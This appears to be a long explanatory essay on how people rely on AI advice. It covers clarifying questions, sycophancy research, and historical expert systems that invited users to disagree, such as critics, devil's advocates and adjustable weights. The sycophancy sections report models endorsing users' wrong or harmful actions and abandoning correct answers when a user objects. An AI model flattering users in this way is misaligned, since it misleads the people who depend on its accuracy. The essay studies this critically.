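AI assistants increasingly ask questions before they answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such questions affect the way people treat the answer. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Every participant then received one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one.

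| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted an answer with an error unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, though their trust in the assistant did not measurably change. They were most likely to miss errors on the points it had asked about, accepting 60% of answers with such an error, compared with 43% when the error concerned something else. For instance, the assistant asks whether a user wants to install a lock himself, and he says yes. It then recommends a lock for self-installation that arrives in two weeks, although he needs it within one. He overlooks the deadline because the answer matches what he has just said.

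The experiment does not measure the main benefit of clarifying questions, that they can prevent errors, because Zheng and colleagues planted the same number of errors in both groups. If users accept 39% of wrong answers without questions and 52% with them, the questions reduce the number of accepted errors only if they prevent more than a quarter of the errors (0.39 / 0.52 = 0.75). Questions about taste would not prevent that many, but good questions might well have done so in the Oxford trial, where over half of the sampled first messages were incomplete.

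The higher acceptance of correct answers is also partly justified. When the assistant asked no questions, it chose at random between the user's possible preferences, so some people had good reason to ask for changes even to an answer that met every requirement.

### Terms with two meanings

Unlike some missing facts, an ambiguous term leaves no visible gap. Suppose a manager asks whether sales rose in May, meaning orders, and the assistant reads a spreadsheet of invoices. Orders fell, but the firm invoiced a backlog from April, so the assistant correctly reports a rise, and the manager hires another salesperson. Neither the question nor the answer looks odd, and orders and invoices may rise and fall together in most months, which makes the difference harder to discover.

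People catch many such differences by asking, rephrasing and confirming. Zheng and colleagues cite work by Shaikh and colleagues, who found that language models do this far less than people do and tend to carry on as if both sides understood each other. The experiments described so far did not vary the meaning of a term, so we can't estimate from them how often this mistake leads to a bad decision. An easy precaution is for the system to include the meaning it uses in its answer ("invoices issued in May rose by 8%"), so that the manager can see the mismatch without having suspected one.

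### False beliefs and training on approval

A user with a false belief needs the system to contradict her. Sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than be accurate, makes the system less likely to do so.

One cause is the way developers train the models. A language model first learns to predict the text in a large collection of documents. Developers then show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and use their choices to train a second model to score answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

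Suppose a user's message contains a mistake, and raters compare an answer that corrects it with one that agrees. Suppose also that they choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, because some don't spot the mistake and others dislike the correction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning choices into scores, the agreeable answer then scores higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. This advantage is small, but a model trained to maximize the score may learn to agree in far more than 55% of such cases.

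Several experiments suggest that people reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that participants rated answers that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality than answers that didn't, and were 13% more likely to want to use the system again. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated a strongly sycophantic assistant 4.47 out of 5 for respect and an objective one 3.66.

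But people seem to want only so much agreement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared a typical assistant with one told to make users feel confident in their leanings. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable.

Sycophancy also has sources other than training on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Every model that had only learned to predict text already shifted its answers toward a claim in the prompt, plausibly because later text in a document usually agrees with earlier text. Giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent at that stage, but it appeared in every model with further training. That training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the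 result doesn't show that human approval alone is responsible.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people on requests for personal advice. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

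The headline result is that models endorse users' actions "49% more often" than people do. Stanford (2026) says in a news summary that this figure combines the advice questions with the Reddit posts. Because of how the researchers selected the posts, the human rate for them is zero, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The figure therefore appears to be a difference in percentage points. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, which would put the models at about 87%.

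These rates leave out the many answers that took no clear side. The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and report an endorsement rate of 47%. For the median model, only 1,432 answers explicitly took a side, so the models endorsed roughly a tenth of all the statements. That is still worrying, but much less than the half a reader might assume.

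### What agreement does to the user's judgement

In the most realistic of Cheng and colleagues' three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Those whose model took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those whose model disagreed with them. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used invented conflicts.

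Both groups talked to an AI that took a definite position, and there was no control group that made the same judgement without such an AI. We therefore can't tell how much the agreeable model raised people's conviction and how much the critical one lowered it.

Agreement can mislead even a user who reasons well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that when an assistant picks examples to fit a user's hypothesis and she takes them for a fair sample, she becomes more confident without learning whether she is right. Suppose she is trying to guess a hidden rule about numbers and thinks "only even numbers" and "any number" equally likely. The assistant shows her three even numbers. If the rule allowed any number, a random sample of three would be all even only one time in eight, so she now considers "only even numbers" eight times as likely as the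 alternative. But the assistant would have shown her even numbers whatever the rule was, so the examples give her no reason to favor either rule. In an accompanying experiment, people who used an unmodified GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first and third rounds.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results point the other way. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how much stock to produce under uncertain demand and what a company would earn. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI or went straight to the decision. The standard assistant was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it drew people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a right answer.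 Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the AI to push people further apart.

This is probably because even one-sided advice contained arguments the user hadn't considered. A more sycophantic version of the assistant drew people together less, but it still didn't push them further apart than having no AI did.

These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared an agreeable AI with a critical one rather than with no AI. The participants' situations also differed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants leaned slightly one way on an unfamiliar problem, and the suggested first message described the problem for them, so they had little opportunity to leave out a fact. Someone who describes her own quarrel or business chooses what to mention and may have believed her version for years.

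### Whether newer models agree less

Most of the models in the experiments with people are now old, and newer ones do better on some measures. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compares how often 106 models agree when a user asks a neutral question and when the user adds a confident "right?". Adding "right?" raised agreement by 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Among Anthropic's models, the effect went from a 7-point rise for Claude 3 Haiku to a 39-point fall for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

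This is less sycophantic but not neutral, because a model unaffected by the user's tone would show no change. A model that disagrees because a user sounds confident may talk her out of a correct belief. AI deliberately told to oppose the user carries the same risk.

Other measures show little or no progress. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell back to 1.48 in generation 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models and found no clear trend over time in how one-sided the replies were. Anthropic's audit of its own models, reported in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), found a small improvement, from 1.77 for Opus 5 to 1.60 for Claude Opus 5.5 on a ten-point scale where lower is better.

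The measures differ because they count different behaviour. Newer models seem less likely to agree with a user just because she wants them to. There is less evidence that they have stopped selecting arguments that favour her, and such selection is harder for her to notice than open agreement.

### Overconfident overrides

People who think too highly of their own judgement may reject correct advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which participants who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI.

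A calculation shows how overrating one's own accuracy leads to this mistake. Suppose the clerk sorts emails correctly 60% of the time and the assistant 85% of the time, and that their errors are independent. In 100 emails, only she is right on 9 (0.60 × 0.15) and only the assistant is right on 34 (0.40 × 0.85). When they disagree, she is therefore right 9 times out of 43, or 21%.

Now suppose she believes she is right 90% of the time. By the same calculation, she expects to be right in 61% of disagreements, so keeping her own answer seems sensible even though she knows the assistant's true accuracy. If she overrules the assistant whenever they disagree, she gets 60 emails right instead of 85.

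People who disagree with an AI don't always override its advice. Rahman and colleagues had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for its own ranking, and then rank them again. Those who started further from the AI's ranking moved more toward it, although they judged its advice less correct. But they also had further to move, and since no ranking was clearly right, the experiment can't show whether they should have kept their original rankings.

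A sycophantic assistant makes an overconfident override harder to catch. If the clerk replies that an email is obviously genuine, the assistant may withdraw its warning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that when a user objects and names another answer, most fully trained models give up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The clerk therefore can't judge from the withdrawal how strong the warning was, but she is likely to take it as confirmation that the email is genuine.

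### Testing the user's claims

*Controlling Bias in User Assertions in Expert Decision Support Systems* (Paradice and Courtney, 1986) describes a program that tested managers' claims. Paradice and Courtney were building systems to help managers work out the causes of business problems. Such systems rely on experienced managers for information about what affects what, such as whether advertising raises sales, and those managers may be wrong.

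When a manager entered a claim about cause and effect, the program compared it with a database of historical figures. It used path analysis, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each assumed cause is related to an effect while holding the other assumed causes constant. If the figures did not support the claim, the manager could still add it to the system's knowledge, because a true claim may lack support in the available data. The program also kept rejected claims in a "rejection base" and tested them again later, in case new data changed the result. Critiquing systems also start from the user's input, but they comment on a whole plan.

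An agreeable adviser would accept a false claim of this kind and base its advice on it. Suppose a dealer in office chairs normally sells 400 a month. In May she ran a radio advert and sold 600. She plans two adverts for November and asks an AI assistant how many chairs to order, "given that each advert brings in 200 extra sales". The assistant congratulates her on the campaign and calculates 400 + 2 × 200 = 800.

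The arithmetic is correct, but she hasn't mentioned that she also cut her prices in May. The previous October she had made the same price cut without an advert and sold 580 chairs, so the advert seems to have added only about 20 sales. Two adverts at full price would bring November's sales to about 440. She orders 800 chairs, has to return 360 and loses 20 euros on each, or 7,200 euros in total.

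The assistant could have caught the mistake before calculating anything by asking "What else changed in May?". It could also reasonably ask whether she would rather run out of chairs or have some left over, but her answer wouldn't show whether the figure of 200 is right. If Zheng and colleagues' results apply here, answering that question could even make her check the order less carefully.

Paradice and Courtney's program would have tested the claim when she entered it. If its database included prices, October's figures would have been evidence against advertising having a large effect, although a reliable test would need many more months of data. If the database held only adverts and sales, May's figures would have supported her false belief, and she would have had to remember the price cut herself.

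## Expert systems that asked their users to disagree

Paradice and Courtney's program tested what managers told it. Expert systems could also make mistakes that only the user was in a position to notice, and by the mid-1980s the trade press was warning buyers about this. Tebbutt (1985), in *The Wisdom of Machine Intelligence*, describes an expert system beside a production line in a cigarette factory. When the machine starts mangling cigarettes, the operator describes the damage to the program, which may ask a few questions and then suggests causes and adjustments.

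Tebbutt wants the operator to treat the program as an assistant, because the program lacks general knowledge and common sense. If a rat has climbed into the machine and chewed the cigarettes, the program probably has no rule about rats and may well attribute the damage to a fault it does have a rule for. The operator, who can see the rat, should ignore that diagnosis.

In this column, the operator alone is responsible for disagreeing. None of the programs it describes, or those in two later columns Tebbutt wrote about expert systems, prompted users to contradict them. Other designers built disagreement into their programs. Some programs criticised the user's plan, one played devil's advocate, and some business programs let users inspect the reasoning behind a verdict and change its inputs.

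### Which mistakes a user could catch

Sherman, Sieghart and colleagues (1989), a working party of Britain's Council for Science and Society, looked at expert systems in finance, law, education, health and war. They set out the worries of the time in *The Benefits and Risks of Knowledge Based Systems*. Tebbutt (1989), in *Expert systems present a moral maze*, paraphrases their list of five ways in which such a system can fail. The table adds an invented example of each failure, in which a benefits official uses an expert system to work out what a claimant may receive.

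| How the system fails | Example | What the official needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Its information is wrong | It holds last year's payment rates | This year's rates |
| Its rules are unreliable | A rule about income gives the wrong result for students | Knowledge of the exception |
| It uses a term differently from the user | It counts a lodger as part of the "household" | The system's definition |
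| It receives an input nobody planned for | A claimant's employer pays him partly in food, and the program records no income | A view of how the program treated the answer |
| The people affected don't share its values | It refuses doubtful claims to avoid overpaying | The claimant's side of the matter |

Encouraging the official to disagree helps most when the information or the rules are wrong. If she has handled many claims, she may remember the new rates or the exception for students, but a newcomer has no such knowledge to check the answer against. This fits Tebbutt's remark that expert systems make good assistants especially for people who are already experts in the field.

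If "household" means something different in the program than it does to the official, even an experienced official may see nothing odd. Whitley's thesis, *Embedding expert systems in semi formal domains*, models the types of confusion, such as this one, that can arise between a user and a machine. Whitley built remedies into PESYS, a tool for constructing expert systems.

A conflict of values is harder still, because the official may be content with the answer while the claimant, who may never see the program, bears the loss. Tebbutt (1988), in *Will we let expert systems into our lives?*, reports that the working party proposed a law to prevent anyone from being misled about the nature of an expert system offered to the public, and drew up a code of practice for people working in the field.

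In some uses, a person would have no chance to override the system. A program that detects incoming missiles or a reactor close to meltdown may have to act before a person can take in the information. Automatic trading programs might all try to sell at once, with none buying. The working party also pointed out that nobody can test a battlefield system in realistic conditions, so its faults would appear only when it was too late. Its operators would have no record of past errors to help them judge when to doubt it.

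Tebbutt also gives an example of people wrongly rejecting a computer's answer. By his account, computers predicted the storm that struck Britain in October 1987, people didn't believe the prediction, and the country was unprepared. If he is right, a general instruction to distrust computers would not have helped.

### Woods's objection to the machine expert

David Woods, of the research centre at the American engineering company Westinghouse, argued in *Cognitive Technologies* in 1985 that the usual design of expert systems made it hard for users to disagree sensibly. He describes a typical consultation with a hypothetical program. The user starts a session, and the program prompts for the data it needs. It then gives a solution and perhaps a justification, and the user either accepts or overrides the solution.

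In this arrangement, the user collects data and filters out bad answers, and the program controls everything in between. Woods says designers concentrated on making the program usually right and then used the person to connect it with the outside world.

Designers who think this way see an override as a fault in the user. Woods quotes a proposal that a medical program should let physicians enter the facts they consider important, even if the program makes no use of them. A physician who entered such a fact would reasonably assume that the advice took it into account. She would then be less likely to treat that fact as a reason to override the advice, though it might be the best one.

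#### When overriding is too risky for the user

Woods doubts that users who are formally free to override a system can do so in practice. The user is responsible for the outcome, but she can only accept or reject the machine's solution. He calls this a "responsibility/authority double-bind" and expects people to respond by always rejecting the advice or never daring to reject it.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a clerk chooses between two options, and her employer blames her nine times as heavily for a mistake she makes by overriding the system as for one she makes by following it. Let d be the chance, in her judgement, that the advice is wrong. If both mistakes cost the firm the same, the firm does best when she overrides whenever d is above 50%. But her own expected blame is 9 × (1 − d) if she overrides and d if she follows, so she protects herself by overriding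 only when

d > 9 × (1 − d), or d > 90%.

She will therefore follow advice she thinks is 80% likely to be wrong. If the employer reverses the blame, she will override whenever d is above 10%, and so reject a good deal of advice she thinks is right. An on-screen message encouraging her to disagree changes neither threshold. To change them, her employer would have to treat honest mistakes differently.

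#### How well people filter answers

Woods's second doubt is about whether users can spot bad answers, which he says researchers knew very little about. He says this depends on two separate factors, how well the user can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and how much evidence she needs before she rejects a solution. A design that only lowers the amount of evidence she needs will lead her to override the system more often, but not more selectively.

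The user could work out her own answer and compare it with the program's. This takes skill, which she may lose if the program usually solves the problem for her. It also duplicates work, when a person and a program with different knowledge might achieve more by working together. Woods quotes an account of engineers who design integrated circuits with a layout program. The program leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. He doesn't know why it placed the other parts where it did, so he has to rethink the whole layout.

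An explanation of the program's reasoning would help him, but Woods found that some companies had reasons not to provide one. He had heard developers worry that competitors could rebuild a product from its explanations. Others feared that good explanations would train employees, who might then leave and compete with the firm.

#### What better advice would look like

Woods's alternative draws on studies by Alty and Coombs of how advisers helped university computer users. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for specific information, thought it over and announced a solution with little explanation. The solution usually solved a problem, but often one that only resembled the user's. In the more successful meetings, the adviser and user shared control and worked out together which facts mattered.

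He concludes that a program should help the user reach a decision rather than simply hand her one. It should be able to answer questions such as what would happen if she did something else or what side effects her plan might have. The user should treat its output as evidence, as a court treats a witness's testimony, and combine it with what she knows.

Woods argues from a model and scattered studies. His consultant is hypothetical, and he leaves readers to judge how closely real systems resemble it. He also says that the assumption that users are incompetent is almost always unwarranted. His conclusion depends on users being competent, because those who can't spot a very accurate program's errors do best to accept every answer. His proposal is strongest where the user and the program each have information the other lacks, as with the operator who can see the rat.

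### Programs that criticised the user's plan

One design Woods recommends is the critiquing system, which comments on a plan the user has already made. Silverman and Wenig (1993) explain in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems* that an ordinary expert system takes a description of the problem and returns a solution, while a critiquing system also takes the user's own solution and lists what seems to be wrong with it.

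The office-chair dealer, for example, overrates her adverts and wants to order 800 chairs. She enters her order, her reasons, and her past sales and prices. The program first solves as much of the problem as it can on its own, and arrives at 440 chairs.

It then compares the two answers and decides whether the difference is worth mentioning. She may not want to hear about an error of five chairs, but an error of 360 is worth interrupting her for. Finally, it words the criticism to disturb her plan as little as possible. It might tell her that the order assumes 200 extra sales per advert, but that she also cut her prices in May. She then decides whether to change the order.

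If an ordinary expert system had told her to order 440 chairs, she would have had two numbers and no obvious way to choose between them. The criticism identifies the assumption that makes the numbers differ, and she can check it from memory. A critiquing system may find the fault even if it can't work out the right order, since Silverman and Wenig say that such programs usually can't solve the whole task. They give the spelling checker as a simple related example, since it can find mistakes in a memo but can't write one.

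Miller's ATTENDING, which he described in 1983, applied the idea to medicine. A physician proposed a plan for a patient's anaesthetic, and the program commented on it. A physician who has already made a plan has her own reasons to weigh against the program's comments, and she can't simply adopt an answer from the screen. Designers also built critics for electronic circuit design and other technical work. Some commented only after the user had finished and asked for comments, while others interrupted as soon as they detected a serious error.

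#### Reminding and teaching

Silverman and Wenig say that a competent person can make a mistake either because she doesn't know the relevant fact or because she knows it but isn't thinking of it. Their example of the second is a shopper who decides that all shoes are expensive because the only catalogue in the house is an expensive one. He needs only a reminder that there are other shops. The chair dealer also needs only a reminder, because she knows that she cut her prices.

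If the user doesn't understand why a price cut makes it harder to judge an advert, a reminder won't help, so the program has to teach her on the spot. Silverman and Wenig also recommend steps that prevent errors, such as showing the user a similar earlier case before she commits to a judgment. They admit that no theory yet specified which correction suited which error, and they leave this to experiments.

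#### False alarms

A critic can be wrong, and a user who abandons a sound plan because of a bad criticism is over-relying on the critic. If a critic objected to 80% of faulty plans and 10% of sound ones, better users would receive bad criticisms more often, because more of their plans are sound.

| Sound plans (of 100) | Justified objections | Unjustified objections | Share of objections justified |
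|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 32 | 6 | 84% |
| 95 | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |

The weaker planner benefits from taking the objections seriously. The better one would find that 70% of them are mistaken and might soon stop reading them all, including the four that are right. The same arithmetic applies when users override advice, but here the roles are reversed, so the better the user, the more discerning the system must be. Silverman and Wenig want expert critics to interrupt only for legitimate errors, and they complain that simpler checkers are wrong too often.

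A critic will also raise no objection if the user overlooks a fact that it doesn't have, such as the dealer's price cut, and she may take this as approval. People may also stick to a plan once they have made it, as Schoeffer and colleagues suspect they do with a first answer.

Silverman and Wenig report that critiquing systems were in real use outside the laboratory, but that each took enormous effort to build for a narrow field. Eight years earlier, Woods noted that researchers were beginning to develop such systems, but offered no measurements of whether they led to better decisions.

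### A program that played devil's advocate

A critic objects when it finds something wrong, whereas a devil's advocate objects whatever the merits of the proposal. Raghavan (1990), in *BIRBAL a computer-based devil's advocate*, developed strategies for a program to play devil's advocate to someone making a decision. The program would stimulate and challenge the user with pointed questions, arguments and criticism, and the strategies were detailed enough for a programmer to implement.

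Raghavan then built BIRBAL, a working prototype, to show that a computer could carry out the strategies. The work was exploratory design, and Raghavan's summary mentions no trial with decision makers. Later researchers ran experiments on people and language models in the same role.

A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so its objection is not evidence that a particular plan is faulty. Suppose 30 of a manager's 100 plans are faulty. The critic from the table objects to 24 of the faulty plans and 7 of the sound ones, so a plan it objects to has a 77% chance of being faulty, up from 30%. A devil's advocate objects to all 100, so the chance stays at 30%. A manager who becomes less confident merely because the program objected is making a mistake.

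The chair dealer can benefit only from the program's output. The question "What else could explain the rise in sales?" would help her because it would prompt her to reconsider what she knows about May. The program could generate this question without sales figures or a theory of advertising. This makes a devil's advocate easier to apply to a new problem than a critic, which needs enough knowledge of the field to recognise an error. But the user has to sort the good objections from the bad ones.

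### Programs that let users change the verdict

Business Insight, a commercial expert system for analysing a company's strategy, gave users another way to disagree by letting them change how it weighed the facts. De Swaan Arons, Waalewijn and Flaes describe it in detail in *Implementation and Results of a Prototype Expert System on Strategic Analysis*. It asks about 400 questions on the company, its product, market, competitors and finances, then turns the answers into ratings and combines these into broader ratings.

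In one example, the program rates a company's strength at 43, using nine factors.

| Factor | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity to lead on low cost | 30 | 10 |
| Cannot construct barriers to competitors | 35 | 10 |
| Not prominent | 47 | 10 |
| Poor ability to sustain its position | 48 | 10 |
| Capable management team | 57 | 10 |
| Sufficient infrastructure | 62 | 6 |
| Significant freedom of action | 64 | 6 |
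| Significant capacity to differentiate | 69 | 10 |
| No outstanding legal problems | 75 | 3 |

The user can set each weight between 0 and 10 to suit her market. Suppose she thinks barriers to competitors don't matter in her trade and lowers that weight from 10 to 0. This removes a weakness from the calculation, so the company's strength should rise.

With the formula that De Swaan Arons and colleagues print, the overall rating falls when the manager removes the weakness. They call this rating a weighted mean, which would be the sum of each factor's rating times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. The products add up to 3,841 and the weights to 75, so the mean is 51.2, and it rises to 53.7 without the weakness. But they divide by 90, which would be the sum of the weights if all nine factors had the maximum weight. That produces the 43 in their example, which drops to 39 without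 the weakness. If Business Insight really calculated ratings this way, a manager who used the weights to register her disagreement could push the verdict in the wrong direction.

She would have trouble noticing, because the weights make the program's reasoning hard to follow, as De Swaan Arons and colleagues complain. Ordinary rules would hardly be practical either. If each of the nine factors could be good, average or poor, a complete set would need 3⁹ = 19,683 rules, one for each combination.

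The weights also limit how much a single correction can change the result. If the user shows that the company's capacity to lead on low cost deserves a 50 instead of a 30, its strength rises by less than three points with either formula. De Swaan Arons and colleagues consider this an advantage because one missing or doubtful answer does little damage. But some facts should change the whole verdict, because a company that is about to lose its only supplier is in trouble whatever its other ratings are.

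#### Changing the answers

*Expert Solutions Help Make Decisions Easy* (Bray) describes Quick Insight, which Business Resource Software sold for about $130, compared with $795 for its Business Insight program. Quick Insight interviewed the user for about an hour and produced a 50-page report on a product's prospects. The report also pointed out apparent inconsistencies and areas that needed more attention.

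A user who dislikes the verdict can examine the reasoning behind each conclusion and see how her answers influenced it. She can then change an answer to see how it affects the conclusions, which lets her dispute an assumption as well as the final recommendation. If she isn't sure she can charge 50 euros for a product, she can try 40 and see whether the recommendation changes.

The same feature lets her change her answers until she gets the report she hoped for, with 50 pages that seem to support a decision she had already made. To guard against this, she could change an answer only when she has evidence for the new one, and try less favourable answers as well as more favourable ones. Bray jokes that users can also blame the program if things go wrong, which appeals to anyone caught in Woods's double bind.

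Being able to inspect and change an analysis mainly helps someone who already doubts it. A manager who is happy with the report has little reason to look further. There is also little evidence on how managers used these features. Bray based his description on the maker's online demonstration. De Swaan Arons and colleagues compared Business Insight's results with those of a program they had built themselves, but that comparison doesn't show how managers made decisions.

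### An adviser that people avoided

In *An analysis of users' reactions to an expert advisory system*, Duan, Edwards and Robins (1995) ran two experiments on how intended users reacted to ADGAME, a system that advised players of a competitive business game.

When players could choose whether to use ADGAME, many were reluctant, especially those Duan and colleagues call the "worst" potential users. Players doubted that it would help them learn or make them more confident in their decisions. They did expect it to save time. It didn't, but it appeared to improve their decisions.

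This reluctance differs from under-reliance because players who never consulted ADGAME had no advice to judge. No prompt inside the program could have reached them. An optional critic or devil's advocate would have the same limitation. A manager who is sure of her plan sees the least reason to ask for objections, even though the plan may be flawed because she is overconfident.

It also complicates any attempt to measure whether such programs work. If the people who avoid a program are weaker players to begin with, those who choose it will do better on average even if its advice is worthless. A fair test has to assign the program at random and count the people who receive it but never open it, since even a program that improves every decision it is used for does little good if most people ignore it.

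Duan and colleagues were asking whether people would use an adviser and what they gained from it, not whether they would reject its mistakes.

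## AI that argues the other side

Raghavan's BIRBAL automated one way to stop managers from approving whatever plan their experts propose, a problem management researchers had studied since the late 1960s.

Suppose a baker is deciding whether to lease a second shop, ten minutes' walk from her first. Her adviser expects the new shop to sell 25,000 euros' worth of bread a month and cost 22,000 euros to run, so he recommends signing the lease for a profit of 3,000 euros a month. But he counts every sale as new. If 5,000 euros of those sales came from people who would otherwise have bought the same bread at her first shop, that shop would lose 5,000 euros in sales and save only the 30% that goes on ingredients. Its profit would fall by 3,500 euros, and the two shops together would earn 500 euros a month less than the first earns now.

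A devil's advocate would attack the plan, perhaps by asking how many of the new shop's customers already buy from her. Dialectical inquiry also builds a rival plan on different assumptions. Someone might assume that the neighbourhood already buys all the bread it wants, and propose that she deliver to cafés across town instead. She would hear the case for both plans before deciding. Richard Cosier, who compared the two methods in several experiments, suggests that managers may be able to examine their assumptions just as well without a rival plan.

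In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, Mason (1969) argued for presenting a rival plan. He wanted a planning method to expose the assumptions behind a proposal and suggest better ones. A devil's advocate can show a baker that her forecast is too high without suggesting another use for her money. Mason supported his method with a field study of strategic planning at RMK Abrasives.

Later experiments mostly favoured the devil's advocate or found no difference. Cosier and Aplin (1980), in *A critical view of dialectical inquiry as a tool in strategic planning*, randomly assigned 32 planners from the charity United Way of America to four ways of planning. The planners who used dialectical inquiry generally wrote worse reports than the others, and judges thought the planners with a devil's advocate took a more appropriate degree of risk. With so few planners in each group, a few weak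 reports could have produced this result.

Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a business case and chose a better one than groups that used dialectical inquiry or an expert's proposal. But Cosier found no overall difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry across three kinds of decision. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, also found no difference between the two among middle managers. Some researchers found dialectical inquiry better. The disagreement may come partly from comparing groups that argued among themselves with individuals who read a critique alone.

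The experiment closest to today's AI advice is in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (Schwenk, 1984). Participants recommended a strategy for a company, some after receiving an "expert report". A devil's advocate reduced the report's influence on their final recommendations, but dialectical inquiry did not. Reducing that influence is an improvement only when the report is wrong. People given the written devil's advocate also proposed fewer ideas for individual departments than people who had no help, but more overall strategies than people who read the expert report or the dialectical inquiry.

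### Four designs for the baker's decision

Now suppose the baker asks an AI assistant, which makes the same forecast and recommends signing.

#### A second voice

Below the recommendation, she sees a message from a second AI, instructed to oppose whatever the first one recommends. It tells her not to sign the lease, because many of the new shop's customers may already buy from her. Unlike a critiquing system, this AI would object even if the lease were sound.

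Such indiscriminate objections can increase under-reliance, as they did in the *Beyond Recommender* experiment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that similarly found that a second opinion that disagrees with an AI makes people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI is right.

*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes having several AI agents work on the same question, with an interface that shows where they disagree instead of merging their views into one answer. The agents would have to differ substantially, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues have not tested this design on users. They would like to measure users' effort partly by tracking eye movements between the competing arguments, but they admit that these can reflect confusion as well as careful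 thought.

#### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a design called "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system may rule out unlikely options, and the baker then picks one and asks for the evidence for and against it. She could look at the lease, the café deliveries and changing nothing in any order, and the system would not advise her whether to sign. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a medical equivalent, in which a doctor examining a patient's skin sees several plausible conditions, including melanoma, with the evidence for and against each.

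Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using the "weight of evidence", a measure of how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis. The standard formula is

weight = ln(chance of the fact if the hypothesis is true / chance of the fact if it is false).

Suppose 60% of second shops that lost money were within walking distance of the first, compared with 20% of those that made money. Being within walking distance then triples the odds that the baker's new shop will lose money, so this fact has a weight of ln(0.60 / 0.20), or about 1.1. A fact that made a loss less likely would have a negative weight.

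In Le and colleagues' experiments, people made more accurate decisions with this system than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone. They also relied on the AI less, though under-reliance was slightly higher than with a recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that these participants took no longer to decide. But all three groups had AI help, so the comparison doesn't show that people did better than they would have alone.

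Evaluative AI makes no recommendation, so a baker deciding whether to sign a lease can't simply accept one. She has more work to do, though, and if she asks only for evidence in favour of the lease, she may miss the case against it. This could easily happen with the version in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, which shows evidence only on request. Someone who can't weigh the evidence might do better by accepting a recommendation from an accurate system.

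#### Questions

The assistant could also ask, "How many people who live near the new shop already buy from you?" The baker is meant to answer this for herself, rather than to give the assistant facts as she would for a clarifying question. She may remember that several of her regulars live on that street, which the assistant couldn't know.

*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), which describes an AI devil's advocate for groups, cites a study by Danry and colleagues in which people judged the logic of arguments more accurately when an AI phrased its explanations as questions rather than statements. This result may not apply to the baker's decision, because readers can often find a logical fault in the argument itself, while the baker needs a fact about her customers that isn't on the screen.

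#### Provocations

Suppose the baker asks the assistant to write a business plan for her bank. Beside the sales forecast, she sees a note: "This counts all 25,000 euros as new sales. How much would the first shop lose?" Sarkar and colleagues call such notes "provocations", which are short critiques attached to an AI's draft that the user can act on or ignore.

A provocation points to the sentence that depends on the doubtful assumption, which makes the assumption easier to check. But the provocation arrives when the draft already looks finished and the baker may want to send it to the bank that afternoon. The experiments described in this section did not attach critiques to a draft, so they offer only indirect evidence about provocations.

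### Groups with an AI devil's advocate

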